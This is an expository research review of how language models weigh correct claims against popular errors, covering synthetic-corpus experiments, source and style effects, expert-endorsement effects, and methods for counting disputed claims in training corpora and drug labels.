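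Krestnikov had hoped to explain the difference by compression. A model needs less capacity to store one correct rule than thousands of unrelated mistakes, so it might favour whichever set of answers is simpler to describe. Two experiments in the first version of the paper seemed to confirm this, but Krestnikov has since reclassified both as negative controls.

In one experiment, the program chose at random among several false rules for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 per cent, but its share of the probability stayed at about 48 per cent because the model split the rest between two wrong answers. In the other experiment, a single false rule used a table of 1 to 64 constants, and a longer table made the rule longer to describe. As the table grew, the 86-million-parameter model's share for the correct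 solution rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent against the one wrong solution in the text, but fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent against every solution the rule could have produced. Compression remains a possible explanation, but neither experiment supports it.

Another experiment suggests that predictability matters more. It kept the same list of possible wrong solutions and varied how the program picked one. When the choice was random, models of 418 million parameters and above gave the correct solution a share of about 55 to 57 per cent. When one visible digit of the problem determined the choice, so that a model could learn which error to expect, the share fell to about 44 per cent. The correct solution was still more probable than the error the program had chosen. Krestnikov cautions that the lower share could reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the error.

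### What this predicts for popular errors

When errors are coherent, the model favours the more common version. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model rated the false solution above the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs. When 80 per cent did, that share rose to 90 per cent. Each problem had only one wrong solution, so these pairwise figures are not inflated.

Errors influence a model much less when they are scattered. When a corpus contained four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36.1 per cent of the probability, although it made up only 20 per cent of the text. Each problem had about eight possible wrong solutions. If these shared the remaining probability evenly, each received about 8 per cent, so the correct solution was the model's most likely answer by a wide margin.

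A model therefore probably won't automatically filter out a popular error that people always repeat in the same form, such as the envelope myth. But if most web pages misstated the three-month grace period for registering a published work, some giving one month, some two and some six, a model could still answer three months. Anyone building a disagreement item should count the most common wrong answer separately, because a large total of different wrong answers may pose little difficulty for the model.

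It is unclear how far arithmetic can support a prediction about law or medicine, and one of Krestnikov's own results is an exception to the pattern. With a table of one constant, the false rule always produced the same kind of error, yet the correct solution's share was above 50 per cent at every model size, from 62.6 per cent in the smallest to 55.6 per cent in the largest. The rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct. Many popular errors similarly consist of one wrong sentence in an otherwise accurate article. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

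The false rules in the other corpora were also unusually strong competitors because each applied to every problem of its type, so learning the false rule could help a model predict as much text as learning the true one. The envelope myth does not apply as widely, and the correctness hypothesis relies on that difference. As that hypothesis would predict, the correct solution did better against a coherent error in pairwise comparisons when chained verification steps were added to the problems, but Krestnikov did not measure its share.

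A little evidence comes from ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs assigned the original a higher probability in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs, so they did not filter out this error either. But a swap made throughout the text is again more systematic than a popular misconception, and these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

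The prediction is a reasonable starting point for a test. It also limits how far this work supports the correctness hypothesis, because models showed a clear preference for correct answers mostly when the alternatives were scattered errors.

### Style and the reliability of sources

The mathematics corpora contained no clues about who had written each solution. Web text contains some, but developers usually remove labels such as the web address before training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models then have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

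In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a text's style affects which of two conflicting claims a model adopts. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five biographies in one style, such as a newspaper's, gave the first set of facts. Five in another style, such as a novel's, gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all of them and then checked which version of each fact the model rated as more probable when it was stated in a short, plain sentence.

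| Styles compared | Facts on which the first style won (%) |
|---|---|
| Newspapers against novels | 63.9 |
| Newspapers against social media | 60.7 |
| Scientific reports against novels | 61.8 |
| Scientific reports against social media | 59.1 |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 50.3 |

The model favoured formal, well-spelled text by a moderate margin. It still favoured newspapers over novels when Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the test sentences' resemblance to newspaper prose does not explain the result. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. It also varied between families, from 57.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 77.3 per cent for a Pythia model of about the same size.

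The preference for formal prose could help a statute against forum posts, and would help more in a larger model. But many popular secondary sources are also formal and well spelled. Models in the experiment favored neither of the two formal styles over the other, so style probably offers little help against a news item or a polished explainer site. If larger models are more accurate on a disagreement item, that might partly reflect their stronger preference for formal prose, especially if most of the incorrect sources are forum posts.

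Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour a style because text in that style tends to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they labelled biographies with the names of invented newspapers from two groups, A and B. For some people, they added unlabelled biographies that supported one group's version. For the others, the model saw only one biography from each group. When the extra biographies supported the two groups equally, the model showed no preference. When most supported group A, the model also favoured group A's version of the facts about the people without extra biographies.

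Extra biographies also changed the preference for newspapers over novels. It disappeared when they supported both styles equally and reversed when they supported the novels by nine to one.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar effect with named sources. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions without a source, each matching one outlet's version. For instance, TechNews was 75 per cent reliable if three-quarters of these descriptions matched its version. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

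| Reliability of TechNews | 100% | 90% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched TechNews | 98% | 100% | 92% | 60% |

The model did more than copy the proportions in its data. When an outlet was right three times out of four, the model gave that outlet's answer 92 per cent of the time. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes a related effect during later training, in which a model absorbed new statements more fully when they carried the tag of a previously reliable source.

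Learning which sources are reliable could lead a model to adopt a correct minority claim. If most other text supports what statutes and official guidance say, the model might come to favour them even on the few points where popular sources disagree. However, an explainer site that is usually right would gain the same advantage, including on the points it gets wrong. In both experiments, the two sources made their competing claims equally often, so the studies did not test whether learned reliability can outweigh a hundred pages that repeat an error. All of the models also learned the new facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

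Developers could make sources easier to recognise by keeping labels, such as web addresses, in the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned more efficiently when they saw each document's web address during pretraining. One proposed explanation is that they learned to give useful sources more weight. But topic labels worked about as well, so the models may have organised the material better without learning anything about its quality. In *MAPLE* (2026), keeping such labels in news text gave a modest but consistent improvement when the right answer depended on the country. That could help with legal questions, where a rule that is correct in one country may be wrong in another.

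### Conflicting documents in the prompt

A model that searches the web can find both claims while answering, often with each source named. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other subjects. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not rely on memorised answers.

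Each model had to choose between the two details, first without any sources and then with a source named above each table. One table might be attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media account called @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers measured how much the source names shifted the probability of each answer, and showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or last table.

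Naming the sources shifted answers most towards government sources, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour more popular sources, meaning newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models seldom chose the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, although they had no good way to answer it.

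Repetition could overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a competing claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.90 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
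| One table naming two users | 6.17 |

In the first two cases every model switched to the social media claim, but in the third they continued to favour the government's claim. Repeating the text had a large effect even when both copies came from the same user. A second person's agreement had little effect if the text appeared only once. Search results could easily reproduce this problem, since many sites may copy the same popular explanation while the statute appears only once.

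Telling the models to assess the credibility of sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. When government sources competed with repeated tables that had no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government sources. The experiments used short tables, equally plausible claims and forced choices without written reasoning, so the effects may differ in size for real web pages.

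A person's stated expertise can have a similar influence. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added one line saying that somebody thought a particular answer was right. The person held one of four ranks, and the endorsed answer was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 per cent of questions from the medical test MedQA correctly without an endorsement. With one, its accuracy changed as follows:

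| Who endorsed the answer | Correct endorsement (points) | Wrong endorsement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell below 19 per cent. The model also became more confident, concentrating its probability on fewer options. The pattern was roughly the same in law. Gemma 3 12B answered 46 per cent of a set of law exam questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points when an undergraduate law student endorsed a wrong answer and by 39.7 points when a senior legal counsel did. The effect did not follow rank exactly, since a third-year law student misled the model slightly more than a law clerk did.

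Mammen and colleagues conclude that models built to reason are no safer than others, but their method is a weak test of that. They compared the probabilities of the answer letters and did not let the models write out their reasoning. Without an endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7 per cent on MedQA, about the same as guessing among four options, so it was not using knowledge that an endorsement could override. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

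Their last experiment connects stated expertise with the preference for formal style. The researchers wrote correct answers in the style of an expert and of a beginner, without saying who wrote them, and recorded the difference in the models' internal activations. When they subtracted this difference while the models were answering, physicians' endorsements of wrong answers misled them less. The models therefore seem to represent an expert's writing style and an expert's title in related ways.

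The question in a disagreement item therefore shouldn't mention what a doctor or lawyer said, or the answer will partly measure deference. If the item supplies documents, the model may not follow them. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, across 31 models, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often when the prompt contradicted it, as did models asked about more frequently mentioned subjects, though model families differed considerably. The wording of the question and unrelated text in the prompt also made a substantial difference. A model given the right statute or drug label could still repeat a popular error that it has memorised well.

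## How can disagreements be found, and how common is each version?

Krestnikov knew which solution was in the majority because a program had generated the corpus to specification. A tester working with real statutes and websites has to find disagreements, then estimate how many documents in the training text contain each version, to check that the popular error is in the majority.

### A mining procedure

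The closest precedent comes from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes a task with 50 questions about whether a treatment works, such as whether to put ice on a burn. The organisers took each answer from a credible source. They based the answer to the burn question, which was no, on a page by the hospital system UW Health. Search engines then retrieved pages from a crawl of over a billion English web pages, and NIST's assessors recorded whether each useful page supported the treatment, dissuaded readers from it or did neither.

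A tester can adapt this to any field that has an authoritative text:

1. Choose the authoritative text and note its date, edition and jurisdiction.
2. Break it into single claims that a reader could check against a web page. Section 412 of the US copyright statute yields this one: an owner who registers a song within three months of publishing it can still recover statutory damages for infringements that began after publication.
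3. Retrieve popular pages on each claim, using several wordings of the question.
4. Classify each page as asserting the claim, denying it or silent on it. Where a page denies the claim, record what it puts in its place.
5. Keep the claims that most of the pages taking a side contradict. Some of the others can become matched control items.
6. Send the remaining claims to experts, with passages from both sides, so that they can remove the errors that the earlier steps let through.

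The wording of the searches limits what the later steps can find. A search for "poor man's copyright" will return many articles debunking the envelope myth but miss a forum post that gives the advice without using the name. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer searches on TikTok, analysed 1,571 search results that possibly contained misinformation. Queries about alternative medicine produced 1,322 of them, queries for medical information 175, and queries for other people's experiences 74. The queries differed in topic as well as wording, so the figures don't isolate the effect of wording, but a tester who used only one type of query would have found a very different number of results depending on the type.

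Whoever classifies the pages should do so without the answer key. Clarke and colleagues told their assessors not to consult the organisers' answer. Under the TREC (2021) guidelines, the assessors judged whether each page would help someone searching for the answer, whether it supported the treatment or advised against it, and how credible it was. A tester who only wants to measure prevalence can save time by leaving out credibility. NIST's assessors got through only 35 of the 50 questions, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that the three-point credibility scale may have slowed them down. A language model can classify pages more cheaply. It only has to report which side a page takes, not which side is right, but it shouldn't be one of the models being tested.

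Testers who use small samples will include some claims that most pages taking a side do not contradict. Suppose that 45 per cent of the pages taking a side on a claim contradict it. A random sample of 20 such pages will still show a majority against it about a quarter of the time. A tester who screens thousands of claims will therefore collect many false disagreements, so the claims that pass need a fresh, larger sample before anyone calculates their support ratios. In that larger sample, the most common wrong answer alone should outnumber the right one.

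Popular errors are not hard to find with this method. On the TREC questions, an ordinary keyword search produced rankings slightly more similar to the ideal ranking of harmful pages (a score of 0.144) than to the ideal ranking of helpful ones (0.122). These scores describe the top search results, not the web as a whole. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023) later tested ChatGPT on 100 questions from the 2021 and 2022 tracks, including whether apple cider vinegar works for ear infections. Such a test could also use the assessors' labels to identify the questions for which most of the retrieved pages were wrong.

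### Other places to start

Searching an authoritative text for disagreements is slow, because popular pages will agree with most of its claims or never mention them. Several shortcuts can find them faster, but each biases the collection.

Some regulators publish lists of myths about their own rules, with each popular error and its correction in plain language. But an error usually gets onto the list because it is well known, and other sites can then copy the correction, as Gizmodo and Snopes did with the Copyright Office's wording about the envelope. A test made from these lists will contain too many errors that are already less common than their corrections.

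When a publisher corrects a mistake in a standard or handbook, the erratum gives the exact wrong value and the exact right one. Popular pages may have copied the wrong value from the first printing, but many errata presumably correct misprints that no popular page ever repeated. Also, until the correction appeared, the authoritative text itself contained the wrong value.

Revision histories are another source of disagreements. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 16,501 Cochrane reviews of medical evidence. It found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. A language model had written the questions and labelled each verdict as supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators checked 100 examples and found that 92 per cent of the labels were right. A common mistake was confusing "refuted" with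 "not enough information". The annotators then checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand.

Only some revisions produce a contradiction. The most common change in Vladika and colleagues' data was from too little evidence to a definite verdict, so a page that repeats the old conclusion is out of date but does not assert the opposite of the new one. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,709 revisions of clinical guidelines into 12 kinds. The largest group (541) was new recommendations, which may have had no earlier version for popular pages to repeat. Replaced recommendations and changed thresholds are more promising places to look for contradictions. A collection based on revisions will also favour subjects that change quickly, and its popular errors will tend to be old ones.

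### Questions that models get wrong

A list of a model's mistakes is the easiest source of hard questions, but it is unsuitable for a scaling test. The model scores zero on questions chosen because it failed them, whatever caused the failures. Its score will rise on a second run only if some of the failures were accidental. If the model is the largest in its family, the family will seem to get worse with size.

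TruthfulQA shows how much selecting questions with one model can affect a comparison between models. On the questions that nobody had tried on GPT-3, the largest GPT-3 model and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J had almost the same average truth score, 0.284 and 0.287. Lin and colleagues' overall averages imply scores of about 0.14 and 0.24 on the questions they had selected using GPT-3, a gap of about ten points.

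Using several models to choose the questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the questions that a panel keeps, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose four models vote, and the test keeps a question if fewer than two of them get it right. When exactly one of the other three is right, the test keeps the question only if the fourth model is wrong. The fourth model therefore scores zero on the questions kept this way. If an outside model had voted in its place, the test might have kept some questions that the fourth model could answer.

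Li measured this penalty using stored answers from two benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, it was 4.07 percentage points when eight models voted and 0.39 points when 96 did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, it was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 points with 64.

Models that never voted can also be put at a disadvantage if they are related to ones that did. When half of an eight-model BigCodeBench panel came from one family, the family's other models were at a disadvantage of 0.66 points compared with a more varied panel. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, researchers removed questions based on the votes of eight models, four of which were Llama 2 or its relatives. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed between the full set of MMLU questions and those that MMLU-Pro kept. In every pair, the model that fell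 behind was descended from Llama 2. A later review also removed some questions, so the vote may not fully explain the reversals.

This is a particular problem for a scaling test, which compares related models of different sizes. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reported that filtering with one model can make a test unfairly hard for other models built on the same base. On two of its datasets, filtering with the strongest models also pushed all scores to between about 35 and 45 per cent, where a few questions can change a model's rank. A tester can still use a model's mistakes to choose which parts of a statute to read, and then write new items without trying them on any model, but those items may lean towards that model's weak points. Lin and colleagues, for example, wrote their untested questions after seeing what GPT-3 got wrong.

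### Six causes of disagreement

Popular pages and authoritative texts disagree for several reasons, and the reason affects how a tester should word an item and count the pages.

Folk rules, such as the envelope myth and putting ice on a burn, never came from an authoritative text. They are the easiest to count, because a page either gives the advice or rejects it. They are also the most likely to attract debunkers.

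Popular sources can oversimplify by merging rules that the specialist text keeps separate. For example, some pages tell songwriters to register a song to protect it, which mixes up the rule on protection with the rule on suing. This advice is wrong about protection but roughly right about lawsuits, so the test question has to be about protection.

Other pages give the general rule correctly but leave out an exception. An article might warn that late registration forfeits statutory damages but not mention the three-month grace period. Anyone relying on that article would give the wrong answer when the exception applies. The tester should decide in advance whether such an omission counts as a contradiction, and could report the support ratio both ways. A model may also omit the exception on its own. When Zeng and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the old recommendation and the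 new evidence, one of its common errors was leaving out a critical qualification. A wrong answer on such an item is therefore weaker evidence that the model copied a popular page.

A superseded rule was correct when people first wrote about it. In 2011, a Cochrane review concluded that researchers needed larger studies to know whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. Older conclusions have had more time to spread. When Vladika and colleagues searched for the titles of Cochrane reviews in Dolma, an open training corpus, the average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest. A test question about a superseded rule must give a date, and the tester must check that the new rule appeared well before the model's training data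 ends.

Sometimes a page gives a rule from another jurisdiction. When Lin and colleagues asked which relatives people may not marry in California, GPT-3 answered first cousins. First-cousin marriage is legal in California but not in many other US states. Pages that give a rule without naming a place are hard to classify, because they may be right about the place the writer had in mind.

The last cause is a technical term that people read in its everyday sense. The grace period in section 412 runs from publication, which the US statute defines as distributing copies to the public. A performance alone doesn't count, so a musician who thinks she published a song by performing it at a concert, and counts from that date, will get the deadline wrong. Keyword searches help least here, because the correct and incorrect pages use the same word.

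### Twelve disputed medical claims

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) measured how often training corpora support disputed medical claims and compared the results with models' answers. They chose 12 keyword pairs, such as "vaccines" and "autism", each representing a claim that researchers have disputed or debunked. They searched for these pairs in three open corpora: RedPajama (1.2 trillion tokens), Dolma (2.3 trillion) and C4 (0.15 trillion, from web pages collected in 2019).

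For each pair, the researchers found all the documents that contained both keywords. Many of these had nothing to do with the claim, since a long web page can mention vaccines in one place and autism in another. They therefore looked for documents with the two keywords within 200 characters of each other and took at most 100 of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each of these as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. The support ratio leaves out the unknown documents:

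support ratio = support / (support + against)

To estimate how many documents in the whole corpus support the claim, the researchers scaled up from the sample:

supporting documents = *N* × *c* × support / (support + against + unknown)

Here *N* is the number of documents containing both keywords, and *c* is the share of examined documents in which the keywords are close together. As an invented example, suppose 300,000 documents contain both keywords, and the researchers examine 250 of them to find 100 with the keywords close together, so *c* is 0.4. If 27 of those 100 support the claim, 63 oppose it and 10 are unknown, the support ratio is 27 / 90, or 30 per cent. The estimated number of supporting documents is 300,000 × 0.4 × 0.27, or 32,400.

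| Keywords | Dolma: support ratio | Dolma: supporting documents | C4: support ratio | RedPajama: support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 330 | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 75% | 56% |
| Gerson (a diet-based therapy), cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 46,000 | 44% | 25% |
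| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% | 27,000 | – | 35% |
| Mask, oxygenation | 29% | 390 | 0% | 33% |
| Chelation, autism | 23% | 990 | 44% | 24% |
| Chelation, cancer | 20% | 780 | 19% | 0% |
| 5G, COVID | 13% | 7,000 | – | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach sold as a remedy), autism | 6% | 120 | 58% | 5% |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 330 | 4% | 10% |

Only three of the 12 claims had majority support in Dolma. The claim about vaccines and autism had by far the most supporting documents, about 46,000, but more than twice as many opposed it. This confirms the doubt about TruthfulQA and similar tests, since a well-known falsehood can be common and still in the minority.

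Samples of 100 or fewer have a wide margin of error. Even if all 100 documents took a side, the 95 per cent interval would be about 51 to 71 per cent for fluoride and about 42 to 62 per cent for Gerson therapy, so the Gerson claim may not have a majority. Some opposition is normal even for a true claim. The researchers classified 17 per cent of the relevant Dolma documents as opposing the statement that the MMR vaccine is safe and effective against measles, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

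Jia and colleagues then asked the models directly whether there was any evidence for a claim, and separately asked how it worked, as if it were true. Four general-purpose assistants supported the false claim in 10 per cent of answers to the direct questions and 31 per cent of answers to the questions that assumed it was true. To compare models with corpora, the researchers gave each answer 0 points for denying the claim, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for supporting it, and added the points from both questions.

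The support ratio predicted these scores better than the number of supporting documents. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.28 for the ratio and −0.20 for the count. When the researchers split the claims into halves by support ratio, Alpaca, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, averaged 0.50 on the lower half and 1.50 on the upper half. When they split the claims by count instead, Alpaca averaged 1.33 on the lower half and 0.67 on the upper. No model trained on the three corpora rejected the claims about fluoride or magnet therapy, although magnet therapy had only about 330 supporting documents in Dolma.

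The result makes sense, because a count of supporting documents ignores how many oppose the claim. But it rests on only 12 claims, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neither correlation is strong. The average for OLMo, the assistant trained on Dolma, rose from 0.33 in the lower half to 0.67 in the upper half. With six claims in each half, that is a total difference of two points, or one more answer supporting a false claim. The models had also gone through post-training, which may have taught them to reject some famous myths regardless of the corpus.

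Another part of the study supports reading a sample of documents instead of only counting matches. Jia and colleagues tested whether models understood medical abbreviations, some of which have other meanings, such as "CA" for both cancer and California. Raw counts of documents containing an abbreviation and its full form correlated with the models' accuracy at 0.44 to 0.66. After GPT-4o read a sample and the researchers adjusted the counts for irrelevant documents, the correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.72.

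### Searching the training text

Jia and colleagues used the search tools from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which count the documents that contain a word, a phrase or a combination of them. The paper also lists which models were trained on which corpus. The Pythia and GPT-Neo/J models were trained on the Pile, a corpus of about 211 million documents, so a tester can search the text they learned from. For Meta's LLaMA, a tester can search RedPajama, which only approximates the model's training data.

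*Infini-gram* (2024) offers a faster way to count exact phrases. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. The index takes 7 bytes per token. One large computer can build it for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, using 10 terabytes of disk space. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compresses the index.

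These tools can be hard to access. Jia and colleagues lost access to the RedPajama index during their study. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) report in *InfiniSearch* that the indexes behind *What's In My Big Data?* and a similar tool for the ROOTS corpus are either no longer public or must be self-hosted. They know of only one public index of a training corpus on this scale, which is infini-gram's.

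Exact searches also miss pages that express a claim in other words. For example, a search for "fluoride" and "cancer" would miss a post about tap water giving people tumours. To find such pages, Ruckdeschel and colleagues had a language model suggest synonyms and related terms for each query. On 301 test queries, the original key terms found an average of 69.6 per cent of the relevant documents. Adding synonyms raised this to 82.3 per cent, and adding related terms to 85.0 per cent. The wider search also returned millions of irrelevant documents, so the researchers needed further steps to filter them.

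Searches that require two terms to appear together, like those for the 12 medical claims, can miss relevant pages. In Ruckdeschel and colleagues' tests, 37.7 per cent of the relevant documents that any search could find matched only one of the terms. This need not distort a support ratio if the same share of missed pages and found pages support the claim. But people who repeat a folk rule may well use more informal language than people who debunk it, in which case the search would make the rule look less popular than it is.

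An exact match can also be misleading. OLMoTrace, a tool that finds phrases from a model's answer in its training data, linked part of an answer about trauma to a page about nicotine and caffeine because both contained the words "lead to similar symptoms such as anxiety". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) finds approximate matches in corpora of trillions of tokens, and its developers have used it to find paraphrases. A person or a model still has to read a sample of the results from either tool to see which side of the disagreement each document supports.

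A tester can count more precisely when a model's training run is fully public. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted terms in the batches of text that OLMo processed, which shows how often they had appeared by any given point in training. It counted a fact each time the subject and object appeared together, citing earlier work that found this method fairly accurate. The method would not be accurate for disputed claims, because texts debunking a claim contain the same two terms.

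### Copies and secret training data

Web corpora contain many copies of the same text. Jia and colleagues found that low-quality and duplicated documents made up a "shockingly large fraction" of their samples. Many of the documents that GPT-4o had classified as unknown were long lists of terms, often near-copies of one another.

Copies can make a minority view look like the majority view. Suppose that 61 of 100 sampled pages assert a popular error and 39 deny it, but 40 of the 61 are copies of the same article. The support ratio is 61 per cent if the tester counts every page. If the tester counts each distinct text once, 22 assert the error and 39 deny it, so the ratio falls to 36 per cent. The copies also make the sample less informative than 100 distinct texts would be.

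The right figure depends on the model's training. A model trained on all 40 copies had 40 opportunities to learn the error, while one whose developers removed duplicates may have had only one. Jia and colleagues suggest that counts of unique documents might predict performance better, but they did not test this. A tester should report both ratios and, for the main test, prefer items where the same version is in the majority by either ratio.

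For commercial models with secret training data, a tester has to use an open corpus as a stand-in. Results for medical abbreviations give this some support. Abbreviations that were common in one corpus tended to be common in the others, and the models' accuracy did not correlate more strongly with the corpus they were trained on than with the rest. One reason is that Dolma and RedPajama draw on similar online sources.

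Support ratios transfer less reliably between corpora than counts of terms do. Dolma and RedPajama differ by 12 percentage points or less on 11 of the 12 claims, but by 20 on whether chelation treats cancer. C4 often differs more. For the claim about MMS and autism, its support ratio is 58 per cent, based on an estimated eight supporting documents, compared with 5 or 6 per cent in the other two. C4 also predates COVID-19, so it has no documents about treating the disease with ivermectin. A corpus used as a stand-in for a model's training data should therefore be large and cover roughly the same years.

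The best items for testing a commercial model are those where the popular error is in the majority in every suitable corpus the tester can search. Of the 12 medical claims, only those about fluoride and magnet therapy have a support ratio above one half in all three corpora, and their margins in RedPajama are small enough to be due to chance.

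## What do drug labels and clinical guidelines show?

In the United States, every approved prescription drug has a label that the manufacturer writes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves. The label covers what the drug treats and who should avoid it or take it with care. Clinical guidelines cover treatment decisions, and medical societies publish and revise them every few years. Researchers have begun to test models against both kinds of authoritative text, but so far they have mostly studied facts that popular texts leave out and recommendations that have since changed. A tester could easily mistake wrong answers in these cases for evidence that a model follows popular errors.

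### Comparing each drug with itself

An indication is a condition that regulators have approved a drug to treat. A contraindication is a condition that makes the drug too dangerous to give. Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, treats many infections but can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) measured how often reference texts mention drugs' approved uses and contraindications. For each of 574 drugs, they drew three of each at random from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. They then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 abstracts of medical papers from the PubMed database. Half the abstracts came from a search for papers on treatment and half from a search for papers on harm, so that the sample wouldn't favour uses. They counted a fact as mentioned if the text contained the disease's name or a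 recognised synonym. The word "diabetes" alone did not count for type 1 diabetes.

Famous drugs have longer articles, which mention more of their uses and contraindications. If the uses in a sample came mostly from famous drugs and the contraindications from obscure ones, the uses would look better covered for that reason alone. Rayeed and colleagues avoided this by comparing uses and contraindications within each drug. The table shows the calculation for an invented drug and for ciprofloxacin, whose Wikipedia and PubMed data come from the study.

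| Drug | Uses named | Contraindications named | Named uses × unnamed contraindications | Unnamed uses × named contraindications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Invented drug | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Total | | | 6 | 3 |

Dividing 6 by 3 gives a within-drug odds ratio of 2. This means that, for the same drug, the odds of finding a use in the text are twice the odds of finding a contraindication. A ratio of 1 would mean that the text covers both equally. (The full formula also divides each product by the number of facts sampled for that drug, but this was always six, so it makes no difference.)

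| Text searched | Uses named (%) | Contraindications named (%) | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 9.8 | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3 | 11.4 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0 | 15.9 | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7 | 22.9 | 1.05 |

The researchers found labels for 472 of the drugs and saw no significant gap in them. Contraindications are therefore not too obscure to be written down. Of the contraindications missing from both Wikipedia and PubMed, 11.4 per cent appeared in the labels, compared with 5.1 per cent of the missing uses.

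PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as uses, so a short article could hardly include them all. The gap in Wikipedia and PubMed remained when Rayeed and colleagues held the number of listed facts constant, although it was too small to distinguish from zero among drugs with 13 or more facts of a given kind. Because an article can mention a disease in passing, they also used a language model to check whether the matching sentences stated the right relationship. The model agreed with the majority of four human annotators 95.5 per cent of the time. When they counted only the sentences that stated the relationship, the odds ratios were 2.70 for Wikipedia, 2.09 for PubMed and 0.88 for the labels.

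The annotators' work also showed that PrimeKG uses the word "contraindication" loosely. Only 10 to 11 per cent of the sentences they read about contraindications were prohibitions on using the drug, while more than 80 per cent were warnings of a risk. Just 2.6 per cent of the contraindications in PrimeKG appeared in the label's Contraindications section, and most of the others were in the label's warnings and side effects. The gap in Wikipedia and PubMed is therefore mainly in safety warnings.

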